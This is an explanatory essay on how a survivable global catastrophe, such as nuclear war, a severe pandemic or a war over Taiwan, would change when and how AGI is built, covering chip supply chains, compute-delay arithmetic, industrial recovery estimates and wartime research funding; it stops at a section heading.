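# How a global catastrophe would change the development of AGI

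## What is the question, and why does it arise?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and experts disagree about how close current systems are. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a substantial share of humanity, or disrupts the world far beyond historical experience, without causing extinction. Examples are a large nuclear war and a pandemic much worse than the influenza of 1918. Most writing on global catastrophes covers the direct harm they do and ways to prevent them. A smaller group of writers, mainly philosophers and others who study the long-term future, asks how such an event would affect when people build AGI, who builds it, and how much care they take.

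Suppose the United States and Russia fight a nuclear war some years before anyone builds AGI. Several hundred million people die, some in the strikes and more in the famines that follow, but most of humanity survives. After a decade or two, the less damaged countries have working governments, universities and power grids, and some of them resume AI research.

An analyst could assess a nuclear war by its death toll, which would be worse than that of any war in history, or by its chance of ending humanity, which the analyst would probably judge to be low. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war directly destroys humanity's long-term potential within a century at about 1 in 1,000, against about 1 in 10 for AI. Neither assessment covers how the war would change AI research once it resumed. The factories that made advanced chips might be gone, and military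 laboratories might have replaced the companies that used to lead the field. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, with stronger reasons to rush for powerful AI and less inclination to be careful. One commenter doubted this and thought it quite plausible that people rebuilding after a catastrophe would fear dangerous technologies.

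These are guesses about a world nobody has seen, but simple arithmetic shows why they matter. Suppose the war has a one in ten chance of happening and would raise the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 11 per cent. The possibility of war then adds a tenth of a percentage point to the total risk through AI alone, as much as Ord's entire estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war. The assumed chance of war and effect on AI risk are invented, but under these assumptions an effect far too small to observe would double the long-run importance of preventing the war.

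### The terms

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its central concept is existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition includes loss of potential because, as Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, analysts worry at least as much about outcomes that would be similarly bad but involve no extinction. The usual example is a worldwide totalitarian regime that never falls.

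A survivable disaster would affect the long-term future mostly through its knock-on effects on institutions, attention, resources or values, rather than directly through deaths. If these effects raise existential risk by making other dangers worse, the disaster is a risk factor. They may instead cause a trajectory change, which is a lasting change in how good civilisation's future is, rather than just a delay.

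*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, separates the two kinds of effect with a short formula. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with a catastrophe counted as zero. Write *b* for the baseline and *x* for some action. The action then changes the expected value of the future by

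(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) · *K*_b + *P*ₓ · (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. In the article's example, forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. The first term is a gain of 0.01 and the second a loss of 0.05, so forming the government would do more harm than good, even though it would lower existential risk. The same calculation applies to disasters. A nuclear war would lower *P* if it made a fatal accident with AGI more likely, and *K* if it led to a safe AGI that served a harsher regime.

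Aligned AGI reliably does what its legitimate overseers intend, whether or not those intentions are good. A race is competition in which developers or states give up caution to get AGI first. A warning shot is a harmful event that leads people to prepare for worse ones. Lock-in happens when some values, rulers or institutions become practically permanent.

### The older view: survivors recover

For a long time, writers on the far future mainly distinguished extinction from lesser catastrophes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone, and argued that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed.

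The philosopher Nick Beckstead, then working with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, described and rejected the resulting position in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). The position combines two claims: that the value of the very long-term future outweighs other moral considerations, and that humanity would eventually recover from any disaster short of extinction, with its long-run prospects relatively unchanged. Anyone who accepts both should work almost exclusively on preventing extinction. Beckstead associated the position with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, and with part of the effective altruism movement.

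Several writers support the claim about recovery. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that humans are adaptable and that enough of them could already survive most disasters in stocked bunkers. He ranked AI above other dangers partly because a hostile superintelligence could hunt down the survivors, which a virus or a volcano cannot do. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Brian Tomasik adds that civilisations arose independently in Egypt, China and the Americas, and that where empires collapsed, others usually followed. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that if survivors could share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did, they would regain today's population and productivity within twenty thousand years, a short interruption on the scale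 of the far future. Tomasik is less sure that industry would return than that civilisation would, since no two industrial revolutions were fully independent of each other.

### Beckstead's case against it

Beckstead divides disasters into two levels. In a level 1 event, which could be a very severe pandemic, one connected series of happenings kills hundreds of millions of people. A level 2 event causes human extinction. He avoids the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" here because people use them in different ways and what counts as either depends on long-term consequences that are very hard to predict. The formal definition of existential risk leaves open whether a level 1 event would count, and he wants to explore the possibility that it would.

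For nearly every danger, level 1 events look far more probable. An informal survey at an Oxford conference in 2008 gives an idea of the gap. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100, and Tomasik reproduces these medians:

| Disaster | More than 1 million dead | More than 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
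| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |

The numbers are old and reflect the opinions of people who chose to attend a conference on catastrophe, but they illustrate the argument. The long-run danger from level 1 events is their probability multiplied by the chance that civilisation never fully recovers. Using the median estimates for nuclear war, survivable wars pose as much long-run danger as wars that cause extinction if about one in ten survivable wars leads to a permanent failure to recover. Beckstead gives no figure of his own, but he thinks recovery is significantly more likely than not. He guesses that the total long-run danger from level 1 events is roughly similar to that from extinction events, with AI as a possible exception.

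Beckstead's argument therefore depends entirely on the chance of failed recovery, which he takes seriously mainly because people know so little about it. The last few centuries brought unprecedented growth in science, technology and income, along with democracy, religious toleration and the abolition of slavery. Scholars disagree about the causes. The historian David Christian told Beckstead that certain very general features of industrialisation, such as the eventual use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between people and generations, but added that historians in general do not share this view. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought that the Industrial Revolution depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which other countries would never have developed digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.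 If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed that culture could also end the progress that came from it.

Past disasters give little reassurance, because so few came near the size in question. According to Beckstead, the 1918 influenza killed 3 to 5 per cent of the world's population, the First World War 1 to 4 per cent and the Second 2 to 4 per cent. Only the Black Death of 1346 to 1350 was much larger. Beckstead puts its toll at 17 to 45 per cent of humanity, while the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Global catastrophic risk* puts it at about 10 per cent and says it had no obvious effect on humanity's long-term potential. But the Black Death struck before the rapid progress began, so it could not have interrupted that progress.

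Beckstead compares the situation to that of someone who wants a sapling to become a great redwood but has very little experience of saplings and does not understand how they work. If somebody cut off 40 per cent of the sapling's branches, or it went without water for 20 per cent longer than ever before, its keeper could hardly be confident that it would reach its full height, even if it survived.

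A reader, Colin Rust, objected in the comments that historians usually credit the Black Death with helping the survivors, above all in Western Europe. Labour became scarce, wages rose, serfdom nearly disappeared there, and employers had reason to adopt labour-saving techniques. On this account, social progress followed the largest proportional loss of life on Beckstead's list. Beckstead replied that modern civilisation may be in a different regime from medieval Europe, so even if the plague did promote progress, it tells us little about what a similar loss would do now. Rust agreed that the centuries differ and said he had not meant to refute the general thesis. He thought the First World War was instructive because it killed the physicist Henry Moseley and many other scientists, and arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the next world war.

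Beckstead's reply seems fair, but if the fourteenth century is too remote to show that modern civilisation would recover from such a catastrophe, it is also too remote to show the opposite. This leaves the probability of failed recovery unknown, but not necessarily high. A reader who finds Christian more persuasive than Mokyr could put it at one in a thousand, and could then reasonably keep the older view.

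### Why AGI changes the problem

The dispute over recovery assumes that a disaster matters in the long run only if it permanently damages civilisation. AGI makes this assumption doubtful. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats the development and deployment of AGI as a key moment of lock-in, after which other arrangements could also become fixed, such as a world government, the legal rights of digital beings, and the ownership of resources in space. If that is right, a great deal depends on the state of the world when AGI arrives. A war whose damage people fully repair in fifty years could still have permanent consequences if a frightened military government builds AGI in year thirty. Recovery, whether in Hanson's twenty thousand years or much sooner, would therefore not rule out permanent consequences.

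This argument holds only if lock-in is a real possibility and the disaster would change what people lock in. People who expect later generations to correct the mistakes of AGI's builders have less reason to care about the builders' circumstances.

The idea that a catastrophe could change how AGI is developed took shape gradually. In 2013 Tomasik, whose priority is to reduce suffering, argued that catastrophes matter in the long run mainly because they make war, and therefore a race to build AGI, more likely. Beckstead's 2015 essay is mostly about scientific and social progress in general, but it mentions that advanced AI could end up in the hands of less careful people in a more violent world. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) tried to establish the study of civilisation's possible paths as a field. It found that earlier authors had argued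 either for preventing extinction or for preventing any catastrophe with lasting harm, and that this literature generally lacked careful empirical study of the paths, which made it hard to say who was right. Ord's 2020 book popularised the idea of a risk factor, with war between great powers as a leading example.

The philosopher Will MacAskill returned to the subject in 2025 in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. He writes that survivable catastrophes could destroy existing democracies and leave behind a less cooperative and less trusting culture, and that it is "not at all obvious" that longtermists should put extinction first. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that longtermists in effective altruism also seem more concerned than before with AI dangers short of extinction. She suggests that they may be responding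 to the speed of AI progress, better prospects for alignment and worries about government in the United States. She finds sociological causes plausible too, and is unsure how much weight the shift deserves as evidence.

### How near AGI may be

A catastrophe can influence how people first build AGI only if it happens before AGI arrives, and forecasts of that date differ by decades. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set itself the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would fall short of AGI but could speed its arrival. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100,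 the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) in 2047. Part of the gap comes from definitions. The Institute set a demanding standard by asking about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

How much this subject matters depends heavily on the date assumed for AGI. With an illustrative 0.5 per cent chance of global catastrophe each year, the chance that one occurs before AGI is about 1 per cent if AGI is two years away, about 3 per cent if it is six years away and about 11 per cent if it arrives in 2050.

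### Seven routes from a catastrophe to AGI

A catastrophe that did come first could change the development of AGI in several ways, and some of them pull against each other:

- It could destroy or cut off the factories, power supplies and trade on which advanced chips depend, and so delay AGI.
- Rebuilding could draw money and talented people away from AI research, or a state of emergency could bring public money in.
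- Fear could drive states into a race for AGI, while a shared loss could make them readier to cooperate.
- The disaster could serve as a warning shot for other dangers, AI among them, or people could prepare only for a repetition of what they had just been through.
- Governments, regulators and treaties that might have controlled AI could lose their authority or disappear.
- The lead in AI could pass to other countries, companies or rulers, with different values.
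- A delay could give researchers more years to learn how to build aligned AGI, so long as somebody continues to pay for that work.

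## Would a catastrophe delay AGI, and by how much?

A global catastrophe might delay AGI by a few months or by thousands of years, depending on what survived. Developers train frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day, by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. The number of calculations used to train a system is its training compute, and AI has improved in large part because developers keep using more of it. A catastrophe could slow progress by stopping the supply of new chips, destroying existing ones or cutting off their power.

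### What frontier AI needs

Advanced chips are the hardest input to replace. Nvidia, Google and other companies design AI chips, but nearly all of them rely on one manufacturer, TSMC, whose most advanced factories are in Taiwan. TSMC earned about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and Boston Consulting Group, reports that in 2022 Taiwan had 69 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that does the calculating, and South Korea had the rest. It projected that Taiwan's share would fall to 47 per cent by 2032 because companies were building new plants elsewhere, mainly in the United States.

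These factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and it sold 44 in 2024. AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory. The consultancy GlobalData estimates that the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips (IT-Online, *Hormuz a tech chokepoint that heightens semiconductor, AI infrastructure risks*, 2026).

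Finished chips are mostly in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that the country had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset of large AI systems, and China 15 per cent. The largest system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips and drew 300 megawatts. Electricity is much less concentrated than chips. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, so a damaged country could probably still power a few large ones if it gave them priority and its grid still worked.

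Specialists are hard to move, even for an industry with so much money. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It postponed the opening by a year, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and flew in technicians from Taiwan. The project took more than four years in peacetime, with the parent company intact and able to help.

### What smaller shocks did to chips and data centres

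The best-known disruption to the chip supply is the shortage that followed the outbreak of Covid-19. Carmakers cut their chip orders in 2020 while people at home bought computers, and when demand for cars returned, the chip factories had no spare capacity. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers lost $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Yet worldwide chip sales rose in both 2020 and 2021. The shortage came more from a surge in demand and bad ordering than from lost production, so it is weak evidence about a disaster that stops the factories. It did reveal how little slack there was in the supply chain. The US Department of Commerce found that the typical manufacturer's stock of key chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

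Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted the supply of neon, which is needed for the lasers in many lithography machines. Two Ukrainian firms that made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, according to Reuters, stopped work. Prices rose sharply, but chipmakers had stocks and found other suppliers, and there was no general halt in chip production.

The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 threatened the supply of a more important gas, helium. Chip factories use it to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals, and Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that it has no viable substitute in any of these uses. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium in 2025. Early in the war, Iranian strikes shut down its main site, and the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked its exports.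 Tom's Hardware thought the shortage was weeks away from affecting chip factories. The price of helium for immediate delivery more than doubled, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*, and the American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect at most half its normal amount. Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because its chipmakers bought nearly 88 per cent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

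Taiwan's buyers switched suppliers within months. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the American share of the island's purchases of helium and similar gases rose from under 4 per cent in 2025 to nearly 60 per cent in the first half of 2026, while chipmakers also drew on their stocks. By July the United States was the leading source for South Korea and Japan too, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. The shortage was still continuing in October, seven months after the strikes, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026). But in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), published in November, the chemist Sophia Hayes said she had not heard of any company shutting its plants. SK Hynix had said earlier in the year that there was "almost no chance" it would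 be affected. Neither statement proves that output was undamaged, though a long stoppage at a major chip factory would have been hard to hide.

Individual data centres fared worse. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, citing the Uptime Institute, calls this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers can survive the failure of one, but the strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that six months later the Bahrain region was still offline and Amazon had given up on recovering data held only in one of the Emirati zones. By then,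 most customers had resumed work in other regions. Amazon was planning $220 billion of capital spending for the year, so the strikes removed very little of the world's computing capacity.

In all these cases the rest of the world economy kept working. Taiwanese factories could replace Qatari helium because the United States, the largest producer, still had gas to sell and ships to carry it. A catastrophe that hit both Qatar and the United States would remove that option. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) argues that societies become productive by slowly accumulating different kinds of capital and matching them carefully to each other, so a large disruption can reduce productivity by far more than the share of capital it destroys. Chipmaking is an unusually good example, because a factory with every machine intact can still be useless without one gas or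 one team of engineers.

### From a war over Taiwan to a nuclear war

A war over Taiwan might not be a global catastrophe, but it would do more damage to AI development than many deadlier events. A blockade alone could stop the island's chip factories, because Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy and would soon run short of power. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable, since they rely on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, software and parts.

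In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller wrote that without Taiwan's chips the world would produce 37 per cent less new computing power in the following year. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), a study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, estimated that a year without Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost electronics companies $490 billion in revenue, and that if the loss were permanent, replacing the capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion. Bloomberg Economics (2024) estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion in its first year, or a tenth of global output.

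The figures for chips cover every use, from cars to phones, and AI depends on Taiwan more than most industries do. They also date from before the AI boom or near its start. Since then TSMC has begun making Nvidia's AI chips in Arizona, though the first ones still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Three years looks optimistic for replacing the rest of Taiwan's production. The Arizona plant took longer, and at its 2024 rate of sales ASML would need more than three years to supply 150 machines, even if it sold none to anyone else. A wider war between the United States and China could also halt trade between them and bring attacks on power grids, which would affect the chips they already have.

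Covid-19 is a poor guide to a severe pandemic. The World Health Organization attributes about 15 million excess deaths to it in 2020 and 2021, roughly 0.2 per cent of humanity. Luisa Rodriguez, in a study of whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, considers a disaster that kills half of all people but leaves buildings, roads and the climate unharmed. One expert told her of a hypothesis among resilience specialists that the economy would collapse once 40 per cent of people had died or stopped working, although she could find no written source for it. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding society, and several academics at Princeton think that losing half the population, or even less, would probably cause collapse, because modern systems sacrifice robustness for efficiency. Rodriguez and most of the experts she interviewed disagree. She expects that four billion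 survivors would keep food, water and power running in at least some places.

AI development needs more than working power and water supplies. Chipmaking depends on engineers with rare skills at hundreds of companies, and a pandemic that killed half of these engineers at random would leave gaps in nearly every team. But it would leave existing chips and data centres intact, and the survivors could keep many of the data centres running if enough technicians and power workers remained.

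A nuclear war would probably destroy the chip factories and much of the existing stock of chips. The United States, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands all supply essential parts of the chip industry, and each is a nuclear power, an ally of one, or a likely site of conflict. The countries most likely to escape attack, such as those in the Southern Hemisphere, have no factories for the most advanced chips. They would have to rebuild an industry in which they had played at most a small part.

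The length of the delay would depend heavily on whether smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to cause a nuclear winter. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimates that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia that sent 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Other modellers doubt that so much soot would rise high enough to stay there. If there were no nuclear winter, undamaged countries could trade and begin repairs almost at once. Rodriguez expects survivors of a nuclear winter to depend for up to a decade on food that can be produced without normal weather, and few governments would invest in chip lithography during that time.

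### Turning lost chips into lost years

Any estimate of the delay has to account for progress that continues without new chips, since better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer calculations. Effective compute includes this progress by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency.

As an illustration, suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, rates close to estimates published by the research group Epoch AI. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 15 each year. Suppose also that AGI arrives when effective compute reaches some fixed level, and that a war holds training compute constant for three years while algorithmic progress continues. At the end of the three years, effective compute is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times lower than it would have been. If normal growth then resumes, the time needed to make up the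 difference is

ln 125 / ln 15 ≈ 1.8 years.

Each year of halted compute growth therefore delays AGI by about 0.6 years. The delay is slightly shorter if AGI was already very close. If AGI was one year away at the normal pace, developers would need 15 times more effective compute. Algorithmic progress alone would provide that in about two and a half years, so AGI would arrive a year and a half late.

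The answer changes considerably with other assumptions, all of them invented for illustration:

| What happens besides the three-year halt | Delay |
|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1.8 years |
| Half of all AI chips are lost | 2.0 years |
| Efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year during the halt | 2.4 years |
| Compute only doubles each year for three years afterwards | 2.8 years |
| Algorithmic progress stops during the halt | 3.0 years |
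| The largest project gets ten times its former share of chips | 0.9 years |

The assumption about algorithms is probably the most doubtful. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also require chips, and they increasingly use AI systems to help them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. If that pattern holds, algorithms would improve more slowly with a fixed supply of chips, although researchers short of chips would also have stronger reasons to use them efficiently.

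Wear on AI chips would add little to the delay, at least for a few years. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 220 interruptions from faults in AI chips or their memory during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. This implies faults in about 9 per cent of the chips each year. Even if none of the faulty chips ever worked again, three years of wear would remove only a quarter of the stock and add five or six weeks to the delay. After twenty years at that rate, only about 15 per cent would still work.

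Pooling chips could offset much of the loss. Companies normally divide their chips among rival projects and use many to serve customers. A government that took control of the chips during an emergency could devote far more of them to one system, and might fund the effort on a wartime scale. In the example, a tenfold increase in the largest project's share halves the delay. This gain can happen only once, because a project cannot use more chips than exist, and it requires fast enough connections between the sites that house them.

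Growth in compute may also slow before any disaster, because sustaining a fivefold increase each year requires ever larger budgets. If compute would otherwise have only doubled each year, a three-year halt would delay AGI by about 1.2 years, because developers would have missed less growth.

By these calculations, a war over Taiwan that stopped compute growth for three to five years would delay AGI by about one to five years. The calculations are of little use for estimating the effect of a nuclear war. If one stopped both chipmaking and AI research for twenty years, AGI would be delayed by at least twenty years, and probably more, because the survivors would restart with worn-out chips and fewer experts.

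### If industry itself collapses

In the worst cases, survivors would have to rebuild industry before anyone could make chips. Rodriguez asks how long it would take the descendants of survivors who had fallen back to hunting and gathering to industrialise. Her work is a draft from 2019 and 2020, which she later published with a warning that parts of it are probably wrong.

Rodriguez starts with how often industrial revolutions happen. Farming began independently in several regions once the climate became stable, so she expects it to return within years if the climate allows. The return of industry is harder to predict because industry arose only once. Some historians think Rome or Song China came close to industrializing, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, institutions and scientific culture. Rodriguez estimates that the average wait between farming and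 industry is 10,000 years if Britain's revolution happened about when one should have expected, and 90,000 years if Britain was very lucky.

She then estimates how much faster a second attempt would go:

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer accessible resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
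| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. That shortens the wait to between 100 and 3,700 years in her best case, and to between 1,000 and 33,000 years in her pessimistic case.

The largest factor, institutions, has the least evidence. Rodriguez calls her view of them very speculative and bases it on how many have lasted for centuries. But those institutions lasted in societies that kept functioning, and she is considering descendants who have lost agriculture. Without this factor, her best case becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years, which is close to Hanson's estimate of recovery within twenty thousand years.

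The case for books is stronger. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, of which about 80,000 are in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. Survivors could read about germs, crop rotation and electricity instead of having to discover them again. But people can lose a skill even when examples of it survive. Builders largely forgot how to make concrete and didn't relearn it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Rodriguez also accepts that books convey practical know-how badly. This is a particular problem for chipmaking, where even TSMC had to fly people to Arizona to pass on their know-how.

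A common objection is that earlier generations have already burned the coal and oil that were easy to reach. Rodriguez replies that a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850, and that charcoal could replace some coal. Hanson thought depleted resources would matter little, because past growth rates do not seem to have depended on them much. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik points out that this pattern might not hold below some minimum level of resources, since an economy with none cannot grow, but he still leans towards recovery. Judging by the coal figures, survivors of a first collapse would probably be well above that minimum, though Rodriguez is much less confident about a civilisation that collapsed repeatedly.

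Population may be a more serious obstacle. *Population After a Catastrophe* compares three models of population growth and concludes that a full population recovery after a major global catastrophe is unlikely. A small population could relearn how to make steel and engines, but advanced chips would be harder, because a modern chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and its owners recover the money by selling to billions of people. Farming would also occupy many workers. According to *how long until recovery after collapse*, pre-industrial societies had around 50 to 80 per cent of their people in agriculture. Rodriguez thinks survivors could do better with the methods of Britain's agricultural revolution, which allowed one farm worker to feed five others.

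These obstacles could delay AGI for a very long time without preventing it forever. Tomasik quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who guessed that even if a nuclear war killed the overwhelming majority of people, the risk of a permanent failure to recover would be "on the lower end". Rodriguez estimates the chance that humanity would recover before a natural disaster ended it. Using an extinction rate based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, she puts that chance at 97 to 99.99 per cent. With the highest rate consistent with the shorter history of *Homo sapiens*, it drops to between 32 and 93 per cent in her pessimistic case. She has since become somewhat more worried, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for many thousands of years.

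The possibility of collapse makes an average delay misleading. If one global catastrophe in twenty set industry back by 2,000 years and the others delayed AGI by five years, the average would be about 105 years, which is far from either outcome. Only the shorter delays matter for planning within the lifetimes of people now working on AI, and their length depends mostly on how quickly somebody can make advanced chips again.

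## What happens to research money and talent after a catastrophe?

Survivors with working chips would still need researchers and money to pay them. In the best-documented cases, wars and other emergencies moved research towards whatever seemed urgent, and countries that escaped physical damage often spent more on research than before. If AI follows this pattern, a war would favour military systems. The effects of a financial crash are harder to predict. A crash could slow capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, but it might harm safety research more, because work on making those systems reliable and controllable depends on a few rich donors.

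### Wartime research in the United States

In 1941 the US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency that paid universities and companies to do research for the war. It spent about $536 million through more than 2,200 contracts, on work including radar, penicillin and the proximity fuse. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses records of all the inventions OSRD funded to compare later patenting in places and technologies that received a lot of this money with those that received little. The heavily funded places became technology clusters with more high-tech firms and jobs, and the effect lasted until at least the 1970s. Companies and skilled workers seem to have gone where others already were, so early growth led to more growth. American invention overall also shifted permanently towards the fields OSRD had supported. A few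 years of emergency funding for AI could likewise determine which laboratories and methods lead the field decades later.

The war also interrupted the training of scientists. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), Vannevar Bush, who ran OSRD, estimated that the war had kept about 150,000 students from earning science and technology degrees. He expected the country to be short of about 17,000 people with advanced degrees in these fields by 1955.

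The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak. In its most expensive year it cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. More than 80 per cent of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and only 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs. AI companies now similarly spend far more on data centres than on researchers.

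Germany had a nuclear programme too, but in 1942 its officials judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. They spent roughly a thousandth as much as the Americans. A government at war would have the same reason to neglect AGI if it thought AGI was ten years away. It would probably fund drones and code-breaking instead, because they could help immediately.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union's launch of the first artificial satellite in October 1957 frightened Americans into spending much more on science, even though it killed nobody. Within a year Congress had created NASA and approved about $1 billion for student loans, fellowships and science teaching. The annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, rose from $40 million to $134 million. As a share of GDP, federal spending on research and development peaked at nearly 2 per cent in 1964 and then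 declined.

The Defense Department responded to the Sputnik scare by founding the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which became the main patron of early AI research at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. For several years ARPA let researchers choose their own problems. In 1969, during the unpopular Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the department from funding research without a direct military purpose. ARPA began to demand practical military results from AI, and researchers lost much of their freedom.

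The United States had intact factories and universities during both the Second World War and the Sputnik scare, so its experience is good evidence about countries that feel threatened but not about countries that have lost their cities.

### When scientists lose contact or flee

The First World War split Western science into two camps. Foreign journals arrived late, and scientists from the two sides stopped meeting at conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its former allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) dates the break to 1914–1926 and combines two censuses of the world's university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals. The share of citations going to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85 per cent. Citations to pre-war foreign work did not fall in the same way,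 so scientists were probably unaware of the new papers rather than unwilling to credit an enemy.

They then compared scientists who had relied on leading work from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on work from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. The decline was at least twice as large for scientists who relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who relied on the top 3 per cent. Deaths do not explain the result, since more than 6,500 obituaries showed no higher death rate among scientists who relied on foreign work.

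A war between the United States and China could do similar damage to AI research. Researchers in each country build on the other's papers, and many have moved between the two. The think tank MacroPolo found that among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their first degrees in China than in the United States. But the top AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so they have less shared knowledge to lose than the scientists of 1914.

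Waldinger's earlier paper, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), compared the effects of the Nazi-era dismissals of Jewish and other scientists with those of Allied bombing on German and Austrian university departments. A 10 per cent loss of scientists reduced output about four times as much as a 10 per cent loss of buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals lasted until 1980. The comparison may not apply to AI, because a chemistry department in 1940 needed much less equipment than an AI laboratory does now.

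The war in Ukraine is a more recent example. A survey of about 2,500 Ukrainian scientists by Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues suggests that nearly a fifth had left the country by autumn 2022, including many of the most active researchers. Neighbouring countries gained some of these scientists. After a nuclear war, surviving AI researchers would also have reason to move to undamaged countries, if those countries could feed them and give them access to AI chips.

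### What Covid-19 did to other research

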